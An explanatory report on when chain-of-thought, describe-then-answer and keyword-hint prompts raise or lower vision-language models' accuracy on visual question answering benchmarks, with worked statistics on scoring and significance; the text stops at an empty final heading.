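# Chain-of-thought and keyword-hint prompting in visual question answering: when they help multimodal models and when they do not

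## How a model answers a question about an image, and what a prompt can change

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and replies in text. One common test is visual question answering (VQA), in which an evaluator gives the model an image and a written question about it, then compares the reply with an answer that people have recorded as correct. The evaluator can also change the instructions around the question while keeping the image, question and model the same. A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt tells the model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. A keyword hint adds one or more words about the image, such as the name of an object or a mood, to the prompt.

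Such changes can raise or lower scores. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with and without a CoT prompt. The prompt raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about figures and other images, but lowered it from 55.9% to 52.1% on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge.

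### From pixels to an answer

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The connecting mechanism then compresses these vectors and converts them to the format that the language model uses for text. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then 256 "visual tokens", so each token stands for a square roughly 56 pixels wide. A prompt cannot restore a detail lost in that compression, unless the model has a tool for cropping the image and processing the cropped part again.

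The model also receives text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The most common words usually get one token each (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026, *Large Language Models*). According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), VLMs differ from text-only models only at the input stage, so after that they process tokens as an ordinary language model does.

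The order of the image and the question can matter. In Gemma 3, visual tokens can use information from one another but not from a question that comes after the image. When the image comes first, the model therefore encodes it the same way whatever the question is, and a different prompt can only change what information later tokens take from the image. In T5Gemma 2, however, a related model that Gu and colleagues also tested, the visual tokens have access to the question.

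To write its reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the input and repeats. If v is the image, x the prompt and y₁ … yₙ the tokens of the reply, then

p(y₁, …, yₙ | v, x) = p(y₁ | v, x) × p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on everything to its left, so whatever the model has already written, including its mistakes, becomes input for what follows. Welch and colleagues give an example in which the right answer is 2 inches and the model answers 3, with or without reasoning. When the model reasons first, the probability it assigns to "3" rises as its text converges on that number, and ends up higher than it was without reasoning because the text already points to that answer.

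### One question, four prompts

In an invented test item, a photograph shows a railway platform with a clock at ten past four and a departure board that lists a train to Leeds at 16:25. The question is how many minutes remain until the Leeds train leaves, and the options are A (5), B (15), C (25) and D (35).

| Prompt | Instruction added to the question | What the model writes before the letter |
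|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Reply with the letter only. | Nothing |
| CoT prompt | Think step by step, then give the letter. | Reasoning: the clock shows 16:10, the train leaves at 16:25, the difference is 15 |
| Describe-then-answer prompt | Describe the parts of the picture that bear on the question, then give the letter. | A description of the clock and the board |
| Keyword hint | Key words: clock, departure board. Reply with the letter only. | Nothing |

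With a CoT prompt, the model can read the two times, write them down and subtract one from the other, whereas direct answering requires it to do all of this before its first token. But if it misreads the clock and writes "16:20", a correct subtraction will still give the wrong answer of 5 minutes, option A. Describe-then-answer is a form of CoT in which the model first describes what it sees, and in practice the two overlap. The CoT prompt of Welch and colleagues, for instance, tells the model to think step by step "and briefly describe the cues" it would use.

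A keyword hint, by contrast, adds to the input and doesn't require the model to write anything extra. How much it reveals depends on who chose the words and what that person knew. "Clock, departure board" points the model to the relevant parts of the image, while "quarter of an hour" gives it the answer. A hint from someone who knows the true label or answer is an oracle hint. Oracle hints aren't available in ordinary use, because someone who already knew the answer wouldn't need the model.

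CoT prompting began with text-only models. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", which greatly improved their long addition and their ability to trace what a program does. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead put eight worked examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written out. Without further training, the largest models of the day more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with "Let's think step by step", which raised an OpenAI model's score on the same problems from 10.4% to 40.7%.

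The control experiments of Wei and colleagues are still useful, though the models they tested are obsolete. When the reasoning came after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, as one would expect if the benefit comes from having the steps in the input when the model answers. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots didn't help either, so the extra computation wasn't enough by itself. On problems that take a single step, the gain from reasoning was tiny or negative.

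### Where the score comes from

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and it means little unless we know how many the model could answer correctly without seeing the image. Random guessing among four options gets 25% right on average, which is called the chance level. This baseline is too low if some answers are much more common than others. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that more than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, have the answer "2".

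A better floor is the text-only baseline: accuracy on the same questions with the image removed. It captures the model's language prior, meaning what the model expects from the text alone, whatever the image shows. The baseline can be startlingly high. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a college-level exam with figures, without seeing any of the figures. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, ran five newer models on text alone and measured 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Some tests hold up much better. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models lose between 34 and 61 percentage points on the basic version of the questions when the image goes. (A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two accuracies: from 70% to 73% is 3 points.)

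The baseline is itself sensitive to the prompt, which I suspect many readers of benchmark tables would not guess.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, without telling the model. GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly, or 48%, compared with 76% with the images. When they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on MMMU-Pro and on the two other benchmarks they tried. A baseline from a "please guess" prompt may therefore understate how many questions the model can answer without the images.

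The scoring software also has to find the answer in the reply, and a model that reasons for two paragraphs may mention every option. Answer extraction is the rule the software uses to decide which option the model chose. Benchmarks differ in how they treat replies where it finds none. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) counts them as wrong. *SAW-Bench* (2026) uses an extraction prompt that calls for a random letter. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a text-only test, sends them to a second model and excludes any that remain unclear from the count.

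These choices can affect the score more than the prompt being tested. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and the software marks 630 replies right and 270 wrong but cannot read the other 100. The model scores 63% if unreadable replies count as wrong, about 65.5% if each is assigned a random letter, and 70% if they are dropped. A CoT prompt changes the format of the replies, so it can easily change how many are unreadable. That share already varies widely between models, from none to over 90% on the text-only tests in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026).

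### How much evidence is a gain of two points?

Suppose a VLM gets 700 of 1,000 questions right with direct answering and 720 with a CoT prompt, which fixes 60 answers and breaks 40. The net gain is 20 questions, or 2 percentage points. The model got the other 900 questions right both times or wrong both times, so they don't show which prompt is better.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 100 questions that changed. If neither prompt were better, each of these would be as likely to be a fix as a break, an assumption that *MameLoshnLM* (2026) spells out for a comparison of two language models. The problem is then the same as asking how often 100 tosses of a fair coin split 60 to 40 or more unevenly. The test statistic is

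(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 20² / 100 = 4,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven roughly one time in twenty. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives 19²/100 = 3.61 and a p-value of about 0.057, on the other side of the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the verdict depends on which of two textbook formulas the evaluator prefers, the evidence is weak. A 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about zero to about 4 points.

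The same 2-point gain could be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many answers the prompt fixed and how many it broke. With 30 answers fixed and 10 broken, the statistic is 10 and the p-value about 0.002. With 260 fixed and 240 broken, the statistic is 0.8 and the p-value about 0.37. A reader who sees only "70% to 72%" can't tell these cases apart. They also can't tell how many prompts the evaluator tried first, which matters because ten useless prompts, tested independently, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reported that question-and-answer tests mostly came without error bars. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does the arithmetic in a single call.

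### What a changed score can mean

Even a gain that is clearly not luck could have three explanations. The prompt may have brought out an ability, given away information, or changed how the model formatted its answers and how the software read them.

Arithmetic in text-only models is a good example of an ability that a prompt can bring out. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, Kojima and colleagues raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% with their one added sentence. When they used a different phrase to request the final answer, the sentence raised accuracy from 22.7% to 79.3%. Since the sentence contains no facts about any problem and the gain was similar with both phrases, the most likely explanation is that the model could do the arithmetic once it had written out the steps.

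On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions in the same experiments, the apparent gain from CoT disappeared, by contrast, when the answer phrase changed. With one phrase, CoT seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the software was failing to find answers more than the model was failing to give them. With the plainer phrase "The answer is", direct answering scored 54.3% and CoT 52.3%, so a gain of 42 points became a loss of 2. Formatting can also explain only part of a gain. On a task about tracking coin flips, CoT gained 79 points with one phrase and 34 with the other, so more than half of the larger gain was probably due to formatting.

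The main worry with keyword hints is that they can give away the answer. The hint "quarter of an hour" would raise accuracy on the platform question even for a model that had never received the photograph. One can check for this by giving the hint without the image. If the text-only baseline rises as much as the ordinary score, the hint is supplying the answer. Leaks can also be less obvious. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset raised accuracy significantly, and they suggest that models had learned the patterns of public test sets during training. An instruction to think step by step contains no information about the image, so if it raises accuracy, the alternative explanation to rule out is usually formatting.

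Elicitation means choosing prompts and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. Barring a leak or a lucky guess, a right answer is evidence that the model can do the task, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another prompt might have worked. The OpenAI model scored 10.4% on GSM8K with direct answering and 40.7% with five more words in the prompt, so a test that used only direct answering would have underestimated it. Underestimating a model is the worse error when the test is meant to establish that the model is too weak to do something dangerous. Oracle hints lead to overestimates, because the model gets credit for what the person who wrote the hint knew.

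Letting the model reason is the usual advice, and it has largely become the default. Yuan and colleagues told all 27 models in their main comparison to reason step by step. Developers also now train reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer even if the prompt doesn't ask for it. An instruction to reply with the letter only therefore no longer guarantees a direct answer. In tests by Welch and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.3% on MathVista without a CoT prompt. On OK-VQA, though, the ordinary version scored almost 4 points higher when it answered directly than with a CoT prompt, so an evaluator who ran only the CoT prompt would have underestimated it.

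## Describing the image first: early tests on photographs and captions

*Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering* (Awal, Zhang and Agrawal, 2023) was one of the first broad comparisons of prompts for VLMs, made when the open models were small and awkward to use. It tested four versions of BLIP-2 and two versions of OpenFlamingo, plus LLaVA and Kosmos-2. Most of the questions were about everyday photographs. The VQAv2 dataset has general questions, GQA has questions about combinations of objects and relations, and OK-VQA and its successor A-OKVQA have questions that require outside knowledge.

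The wording around the question could determine whether a model answered at all. One version of BLIP-2 scored 41.75% on OK-VQA when the prompt had the form "Question: … Answer:" and 0% when it began "Answer the following question". Scoring also lowered results, because the usual VQA metric compares strings and "The white substance is icing" doesn't match the recorded answer "icing". On A-OKVQA, LLaVA averaged 0.38% with plain string matching and 50.71% after a small language model reduced each reply to a bare answer. Awal and colleagues used this clean-up step in their main comparisons, which removes much of the formatting effect from the results below.

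The table gives their A-OKVQA results for the strongest model, BLIP-2 with the Flan-T5 XXL language model.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (direct answering) | 54.66% |
| A detailed general caption | 51.09% |
| A caption that lists the objects located in the image | 50.53% |
| A caption written with the question in view | 55.78% |
| A CoT prompt | 47.40% |
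| CoT, with the reasoning cut to one sentence | 44.93% |
| CoT, with the reasoning moved in front of the question | 49.94% |
| CoT, majority vote over 30 samples | 54.53% |

### Captions as added text

In the caption conditions, the model received the image, the question and a caption that another system had written beforehand. For the detailed caption, a language model merged several captions from BLIP-2. Kosmos-2 wrote the captions that list objects. PromptCap wrote the question-guided captions; it takes the question as input and tries to describe what is relevant to it.

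A caption may help a model that already has the image because the model receives the image only as compressed visual tokens, while most of what its language model learned came from text. A fact such as "the fruit is yellow" may be easier to use as words than as a pattern in those tokens. The gains by question type fit this explanation. On VQAv2, captions improved BLIP-2's results by 39% on questions with numerical answers, 20% on colours and 13% on counting, all of which a caption can answer in a word. Results on yes-or-no questions got 4% worse, and those on "why" and "where" questions barely changed.

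Still, the type of caption mattered a great deal. PromptCap's captions raised accuracy in 31 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. The general captions lowered it for the strongest BLIP-2 model on all four datasets, by 1.4 to 3.6 points. Because BLIP-2 itself had supplied the raw material for the general captions, this comes close to a test of whether turning the image into words helps on its own, and for this model it didn't.

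PromptCap succeeds because its captions often contain the answer. When the language model inside BLIP-2 received the PromptCap caption but no image, it scored 68.3% on VQAv2. The full VLM scored 66.66% with the image alone and 71.37% with both image and caption. PromptCap is in effect a second question-answering system that passes its answer along as text, and that answer can be wrong. In a sample prompt that Awal and colleagues print, the caption describes an orange mug as "made of plastic", but the recorded answer is glass.

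A question-guided caption brings in information from outside the model under test, though it isn't an oracle hint, since the captioner doesn't know the right answer. That is fine for someone who wants the best possible system, but an evaluator who wants to know what BLIP-2 can do would be crediting it with information that PromptCap extracted from the image. OpenFlamingo is the extreme case. A PromptCap caption raised its A-OKVQA score from 13.57% to 39.05%, and its language model scored 39.27% from the caption without the image.

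In *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Özdemir (2024) used question-driven captions as an intermediate step on GQA with newer models, including GPT-4o, and also concluded that the captions could improve results.

### Why thinking step by step made things worse

For the CoT condition, Awal and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, trying two wordings and keeping the better result. They tested LLaVA and two versions of BLIP-2, the only models in the set that would write out reasoning without examples. Accuracy was roughly 5 to 14 points lower than with direct answering in all twelve comparisons, which covered the three models on four datasets.

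Their examples suggest why. As with the misread station clock, once the text contains a false statement, the answer follows from it. Asked for the colour of a floor, BLIP-2 wrote that the floor was made of wood, that wood is a light colour, and that the answer was therefore "light". The model relied on a generalisation instead of the floor in the image, which the recorded explanation describes as brown wood. Shown a bathroom, LLaVA described a bed and a nightstand and concluded that the room was a bedroom. Shown people standing by a fire hydrant, it reasoned that they must be waiting for a fire engine, when they were waiting to cross the street.

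These questions also require little step-by-step reasoning, unlike the math problems on which written reasoning helps. Most need only one observation, perhaps combined with one piece of general knowledge. Wei and colleagues had found tiny or negative gains on single-step problems even in pure text, where there is no image to misread.

The test itself may have caused a few of the errors. One question shows a picture of tennis and asks for a famous man associated with the sport. Both models named Roger Federer, but the recorded answer is John McEnroe, the only tennis player among the answer options, which the open-ended version leaves out. Replies were also limited to 128 tokens, or about 100 words, which may have cut off some of LLaVA's longer ones before the answer. Neither problem looks big enough to explain a drop this large across three models and four datasets.

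Awal and colleagues first tried to fix the reasoning by cutting it to a single sentence, because long chains seemed to lead the model to invent details. Accuracy dropped further, to 44.93%, so length alone wasn't the problem. Self-consistency worked better. In this method, the model reasons many times with some randomness, and the most common answer is used. Invented details differ from one sample to the next, so the wrong answers they produce tend not to be the most common. But thirty samples only brought accuracy back to 54.53%, just under what the model scored with one direct answer.

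### Eleven apples

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images and is far stronger than the models above. *The Dawn of LMMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), written by Microsoft researchers with early access, collects examples of what it could do, including one with a photograph of 11 apples.

When GPT-4V was asked to count the apples in a photograph, it answered 12. When the prompt included "Let's think step-by-step", it first wrote a plan to identify all the apples, count them one by one, take care not to miss any, and double-check, and then answered 12 again. The plan contained no details from the photograph, so it gave the model no intermediate results to build on.

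The next prompt, "Let's count the apples row-by-row", did produce intermediate results. GPT-4V reported rows of 4, 3 and 4, for a total of 11. The total is correct, but only because the errors in two of the rows cancel out. Yang and colleagues then gave more detailed instructions to find the number of rows, count the apples in each and add up the counts. The model reported rows of 5, 4 and 6 and answered 15, its worst count. The addition was right each time. Finally, they told the model that it was an expert in counting things and asked it to go row by row "to be sure we have the right answer". It reported 4, 4 and 3, for a correct total of 11.

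Yang and colleagues took the last prompt as support for explicitly asking a model to do well, and they used the technique elsewhere in their report. The evidence is weak because they tried only five prompts on one photograph, and the two responses with correct totals differ by a single misplaced apple. They acknowledge selecting their examples and warn that some may work only with specially designed prompts. The example illustrates that a total can be right for the wrong reasons, and that a more detailed procedure gives a model more opportunities to misperceive something.

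### Two images, two captions, the same words

The Winoground benchmark has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption might be "the taller person hugs the shorter person" and the other "the shorter person hugs the taller person". A model that only recognises two people and a hug can't tell which caption belongs to which image.

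There are three scores. For the text score, the model receives one image at a time and chooses between the two captions, earning the point only if it chooses correctly for both images. For the image score, it receives one caption at a time and chooses between the two images, and again both choices must be correct. The group score requires all four choices to be correct. Random guessing gives 25% on the text and image scores and 6.25% (1/16) on the group score.

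Published tables often list 16.67% as the chance level for the group score. That figure comes from an older way of running the test, in which the model assigns a similarity sᵢⱼ to image i and caption j, and an item counts as correct if the scores for the correct pairs, s₁₁ and s₂₂, both exceed s₁₂ and s₂₁. Four random numbers have 24 possible orders, and the correct pairs' scores are the top two in 4 of them, or one sixth.

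The small models of 2023 did very poorly on this test. Awal and colleagues turned each item into four yes-or-no questions. Their best BLIP-2 model got all four right on 7.75% of items, and most of the others scored at or near zero. Many of them answered "yes" to almost every question, which guarantees failure when two of the four correct answers are "no". Adding a general caption raised BLIP-2's score only to 9.25%.

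GPT-4V had far more ability that a prompt could bring out. In *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked it to make the choice with and without two added sentences: "First, describe the image information relevant to the question. Then, provide your answer." They named this prompt "Description then Decision"; this report calls it a describe-then-answer prompt. It raised the text score from 69.25% to 75.25%, the image score from 46.25% to 68.75% and the group score from 39.25% to 58.75%. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, had reached a group score of 85.5%.

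One of their examples shows a cruise ship with a swimming pool on deck. The captions are "water is on and under a vessel" and "a vessel is on and under water", and the choice depends on one detail, the water on board the ship. Answering directly, GPT-4V picked the second caption. When it described the image first, it mentioned the pool, the small Jacuzzi and the sea around the ship, and then correctly picked the first.

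The group score's net gain of 78 items out of 400 is too large to be due to chance. McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.001 even if the prompt had broken as many correct answers as possible. The text score's net gain of 24 items is less certain, because its significance depends on how many answers the prompt fixed and how many it broke, which the totals don't show.

The image score improved the most. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V had difficulty processing two images in one prompt, and a description of each may let the model process them one at a time.

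The prompt also helped two weaker models on the text score. LLaVA rose from 25%, which is exactly chance, to 33.5%, and InstructBLIP rose from 17.5% to 31.5%. A model that always picks option A scores zero on Winoground, so InstructBLIP's below-chance starting score suggests that it tended to favour one option. Some of its gain may come from favouring that option less often.

Wu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V sometimes wrote a correct description and then chose the wrong caption. They therefore split the task into two turns. GPT-4V described the image in the first, and either GPT-4V or the text-only GPT-4 chose the caption in the second.

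| Who describes | Who decides | Instruction for the decision | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | GPT-4V | Answer directly | 69.25% |
| GPT-4V, same turn | GPT-4V | Describe, then answer | 75.25% |
| GPT-4V, first turn | GPT-4, without the image | Answer directly | 72.25% |
| GPT-4V, first turn | GPT-4, without the image | Analyse both options first | 78.75% |
| GPT-4V, first turn | GPT-4V, with the image | Answer directly | 79.50% |
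| GPT-4V, first turn | GPT-4V, with the image | Analyse both options first | 80.00% |

In the fourth row, a model that never received the image scored 78.75%, only five items short of the best result, so the descriptions contained nearly everything needed for the decision. But the first turn asked for a description of only what was relevant to the question, which is much easier to write than one for someone who might ask anything about the photograph.

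Even in the 80% condition, GPT-4V correctly answered only 7 of 16 items about the order of events and 9 of 16 about spatial relations from an object's own point of view. When both photographs came from the same series, so that the people and setting looked alike, it got 21 of 31 right, while humans got about 97% right.

### KeyComp: keywords taken from the captions

If relevance is what makes a description useful, keywords might supply it. Ossowski, Jiang and Hu (2024), in *Prompting Large Vision-Language Models for Compositional Reasoning*, built a method for Winoground on this idea and called it KeyComp. It has three steps:

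1. A standard language-processing program picks out the nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions in the captions.
2. A VLM receives the image and the instruction to describe it in detail using those keywords. The VLM was MiniGPT-4, a small open model.
3. A text-only model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, receives the descriptions and captions, with an instruction to think step by step, and makes the choice.

The two captions of an item contain the same words, so these keyword hints can't reveal which caption is right. A program extracts the keywords without access to the answer, whereas people who write hints by hand find it much harder to avoid giving something away.

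The results below are with GPT-3.5 as the model that decides.

| Method | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.25% |
| MiniGPT-4 chooses directly | 20.8% | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Descriptions without keywords | 21.6% | 21.8% | 9.4% |
| KeyComp | 30.3% | 24.6% | 12.4% |
| KeyComp, best of five descriptions chosen by hand | 42.7% | 27.8% | 17.4% |

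With the same instruction to GPT-3.5 in both conditions, the keywords raised the text score from 21.6% to 26.3%. That is only about half of the 8.7-point gain between the two rows, because Ossowski and colleagues also changed the instruction between them. For the image score, the instruction was the same throughout, and the gain was 2.8 points. The scores are averages of three runs, but those runs repeated only the last step, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a new set of descriptions.

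The low scores are a bigger problem. KeyComp's image score was the best in the comparison, 5.1 points ahead of the next-best method, but no better than chance. About a tenth of the replies chose neither option and counted as wrong, which lowered the scores slightly. The group score was clearly above chance, so the pipeline had some ability, but GPT-4V had reached 39.25% a few months earlier without describing the images.

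Ossowski and colleagues identify the descriptions as the bottleneck. Choosing the best of five descriptions by hand added 12.4 points to the text score, although this brings in a person's knowledge of the image, much as an oracle hint does. The reasoning mattered just as much, since replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, with no selection by hand, raised the text score to 44.0%. The image score changed only slightly, to 25.9%.

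Their error examples also show a risk of keyword hints. For one item the keywords were "behind", "bushes", "pointy" and "rectangular". MiniGPT-4 used all four and described the pointy bushes as behind the rectangular hedge in both images, although in one they were in front. The keywords indicated what to mention but did not help the model see how those things were arranged, which is what Winoground tests.

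### When describing did not help

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, tried similar prompts on tasks where the model must infer a rule from examples. In Bongard-HOI, the examples are photographs of people interacting with objects. Some show the concept, such as a person riding a bicycle, and others show a person and a bicycle in a different relation. The model receives nine labelled photographs and must classify a tenth. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) works the same way with abstract shapes, and its 23 rules involve two to six objects.

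They compared a plain prompt with three CoT prompts for GPT-4V and GPT-4o. The first CoT prompt had the model describe each example image as it arrived. The second left out the descriptions and told the model, at the end, to think about the objects and relations in the examples and what pattern might separate the two classes. The third combined both. The plain prompt did at least as well as the others on Bongard-HOI, and there was no discernible difference on SVRT. The samples were large enough, with more than 1,100 Bongard-HOI problems and about 2,000 SVRT trials for each model under the plain prompt, that a benefit as big as GPT-4V's on Winoground should have been visible.

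Describing the image first may have helped GPT-4V so much on Winoground, and not at all on the other tests, partly because the model can use Winoground's captions to decide what to look for. In a rule-finding task, the model has to describe the examples before it can know which details matter. *Bongard-OpenWorld* (2023), which introduced a related test on photographs, makes the same case, arguing that its images are so rich that it is "almost impossible to convert everything the images depicted into text".

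That explanation can't be complete, because the prompt that asked for reasoning only at the end, with all the images in view, didn't help either. Fu and colleagues think the models had a more basic problem: they struggled to perceive several objects at once. On SVRT problems with six objects, GPT-4V and GPT-4o did no better than chance. If a model can't make out how six shapes are arranged, its descriptions will also be wrong, and reasoning over them won't recover the missing information.

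A later experiment points to a different bottleneck, at least for simple scenes. In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) tested models on sequences of images in which everyday objects appear in one of four corners. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, answered 42% of the questions correctly when it had to remember where an object had been, against 96% for people, even though the prompt already suggested CoT reasoning. Weng and colleagues then had the model caption each image in a separate conversation and replaced the images with those captions. Models that had struggled to reason directly from the images improved markedly, so they must have been able to extract much of the information they needed but failed when they had to extract it and reason in a single step. The two turns on Winoground separated description from reasoning in a similar way. The captions were also easy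 to get right, because the instruction asked for each object's category and location and the tasks depended on little else.

### Winoground after GPT-4V

Two years later, GPT-4V's 58.75% with "Description then Decision" was still the best published group score. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) then tested GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, which reached 69.75% without writing any description. Zhu and colleagues computed the similarity of each image and caption from the model's output probabilities and applied the older scoring rule, under which chance is one in six. Some of the 11-point improvement may therefore come from the change of format, and the result does not show whether a description would have helped GPT-4.1 further.

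They also argue that the usual rule is too strict. Since each image belongs to exactly one caption, they count an item as correct if the right matching has the higher total similarity (s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁). Under this rule GPT-4.1 scored 91.38%, above the human score of 85.5%. The comparison favors the model, because random guessing now succeeds half the time and the human score comes from the stricter rule. Changing the rule raised GPT-4.1's score by almost 22 points, slightly more than describing the images first had raised GPT-4V's.

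## Charts, mathematics and exam questions: where written steps help

A question about a chart or an exam figure often requires a model to read several values from the image and then do arithmetic with them, which most of the early questions about photographs did not. Written reasoning helps text-only models with this kind of arithmetic.

### Read, subtract, compare

For example, a model might be shown a bar chart of a town's monthly rainfall, with 62 mm for April and 47 mm for May, and asked whether rainfall fell by more than 20 mm from April to May. It has to read the April bar, read the May bar, subtract (62 − 47 = 15) and compare 15 with 20 to reach the correct answer, which is no.

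A CoT prompt lets the model write "April 62, May 47" first and then do ordinary arithmetic on that text. As with the misread station clock, a wrong reading can still lead to a wrong answer. If a model reads each bar correctly 90% of the time, independently, it reads both correctly 81% of the time. When the question asks for the exact difference, even perfect arithmetic can't raise accuracy above 81%, unless errors in the two readings happen to cancel out.

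Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, measured how far direct answering falls short of what a model can read and compute. They wrote 1,077 test questions about charts from ChartQA, a standard set of real-world charts. Each question requires comparing, subtracting or adding two values. They tested whether the model could read both values from the chart, whether it could answer when given the true values without the chart, and whether it could answer the original question directly. In another test, the model wrote down the two values in one call, then used what it had written to answer in a second call without the image.

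| Model | Reads both values | Answers from true values | Answers directly | Reads, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 79.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 90.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2% | 98.1% | 61.6% | 82.1% |

Splitting the task added 12 to 24 points. Three of the models scored higher than their rate of reading both values correctly, probably because a small misreading often doesn't change the result of a comparison. InternVL passed both the reading test and the arithmetic test on 76% of the questions it got wrong when answering directly. For the other models the share was 40% to 66%. Different wordings and a more lenient scoring rule gave similar results, so formatting is an unlikely explanation.

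The two calls added no outside information about the chart, so the model already had an ability that it didn't show when answering directly. However, the calls did supply a plan by requesting the two values, whereas "think step by step" leaves the model to decide what to write down.

The models did even worse at answering directly when questions required more operations. Wang and colleagues also wrote questions with three values, such as (a + b) − c. Qwen passed both the reading test and the arithmetic test on 26 of these, but got 25 of the 26 wrong when it had to answer directly. Molmo passed both tests on 57 and got 49 of them wrong.

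Written steps help less when the image is hard to read. On computer-drawn scenes of geometric solids, Molmo counted both groups of objects correctly only 21% of the time, and most of its errors when answering directly were on questions where it had miscounted.

### Listing the relevant details first

Singh, Cambronero and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing GPT4-V on Structured Reasoning Tasks*, tried to get this effect from a single prompt. In their ordinary CoT prompt, they told GPT-4V to use the image to reason step by step and then answer. In a longer "visual Chain-of-Thought" prompt, they first told it to describe the relevant information and list "all relevant artifacts from the image". This is a describe-then-answer prompt with an explicit reasoning step.

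The evaluation used a random 20% of the tasks from four datasets. MathVista and ChartQA are ordinary visual question answering datasets. In Spider, the model has to write an SQL database query from tables shown as images. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the model has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and produce a new grid.

| Dataset | Tasks | Plain prompt | Describe, reason, answer | Approximate net gain in tasks |
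|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 200 | 47.5% | 49.1% | 3 |
| ChartQA | 302 | 75.6% | 79.2% | 11 |
| ARC | 80 | 31.2% | 40.5% | 7 |
| Spider | 206 | 84.3% | 86.2% | 4 |

Singh and colleagues summarise the gains as 1.5 to 9.3 points over the plain prompt and 1.1 to 4.7 over ordinary CoT. They don't give the ordinary CoT score for each dataset, but these ranges imply that it gained at least 4.6 points over the plain prompt on ARC and at most about half a point on MathVista.

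The samples are too small to show much about whether the longer prompt helps on MathVista or Spider. Even if it turned no correct answers into wrong ones, the coin-toss calculation gives p-values of 0.25 for MathVista and 0.125 for Spider. The gains on ChartQA and ARC could be statistically significant. Spider is also a weak test of vision, because the prompt included the table's structure as text and GPT-4 scored 81.8% without the picture.

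The biggest gain came on ARC, the one dataset where GPT-4V was the wrong choice. GPT-4V scored 40.5% with the image and the best prompt. Text-only GPT-4, reasoning from captions of the grids written by another model, InstructBLIP, scored 47.3% with CoT and 51.2% when it wrote a program to work out the answer. An ARC answer has to be exact, and GPT-4V often put blocks in the wrong position even after describing the grid.

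Singh and colleagues also checked the written reasoning by hand. On MathVista and ARC it was correct only 51% to 58% of the time, and some correct answers followed incorrect reasoning. On one chart, GPT-4V chose the right calculation, subtracting the size of the new car market in one year from its size in another, but answered 5.2 billion pounds instead of 4.9 billion. On another chart, it read the light yellow line when the question was about the dark yellow one.

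### Explanations written without the picture

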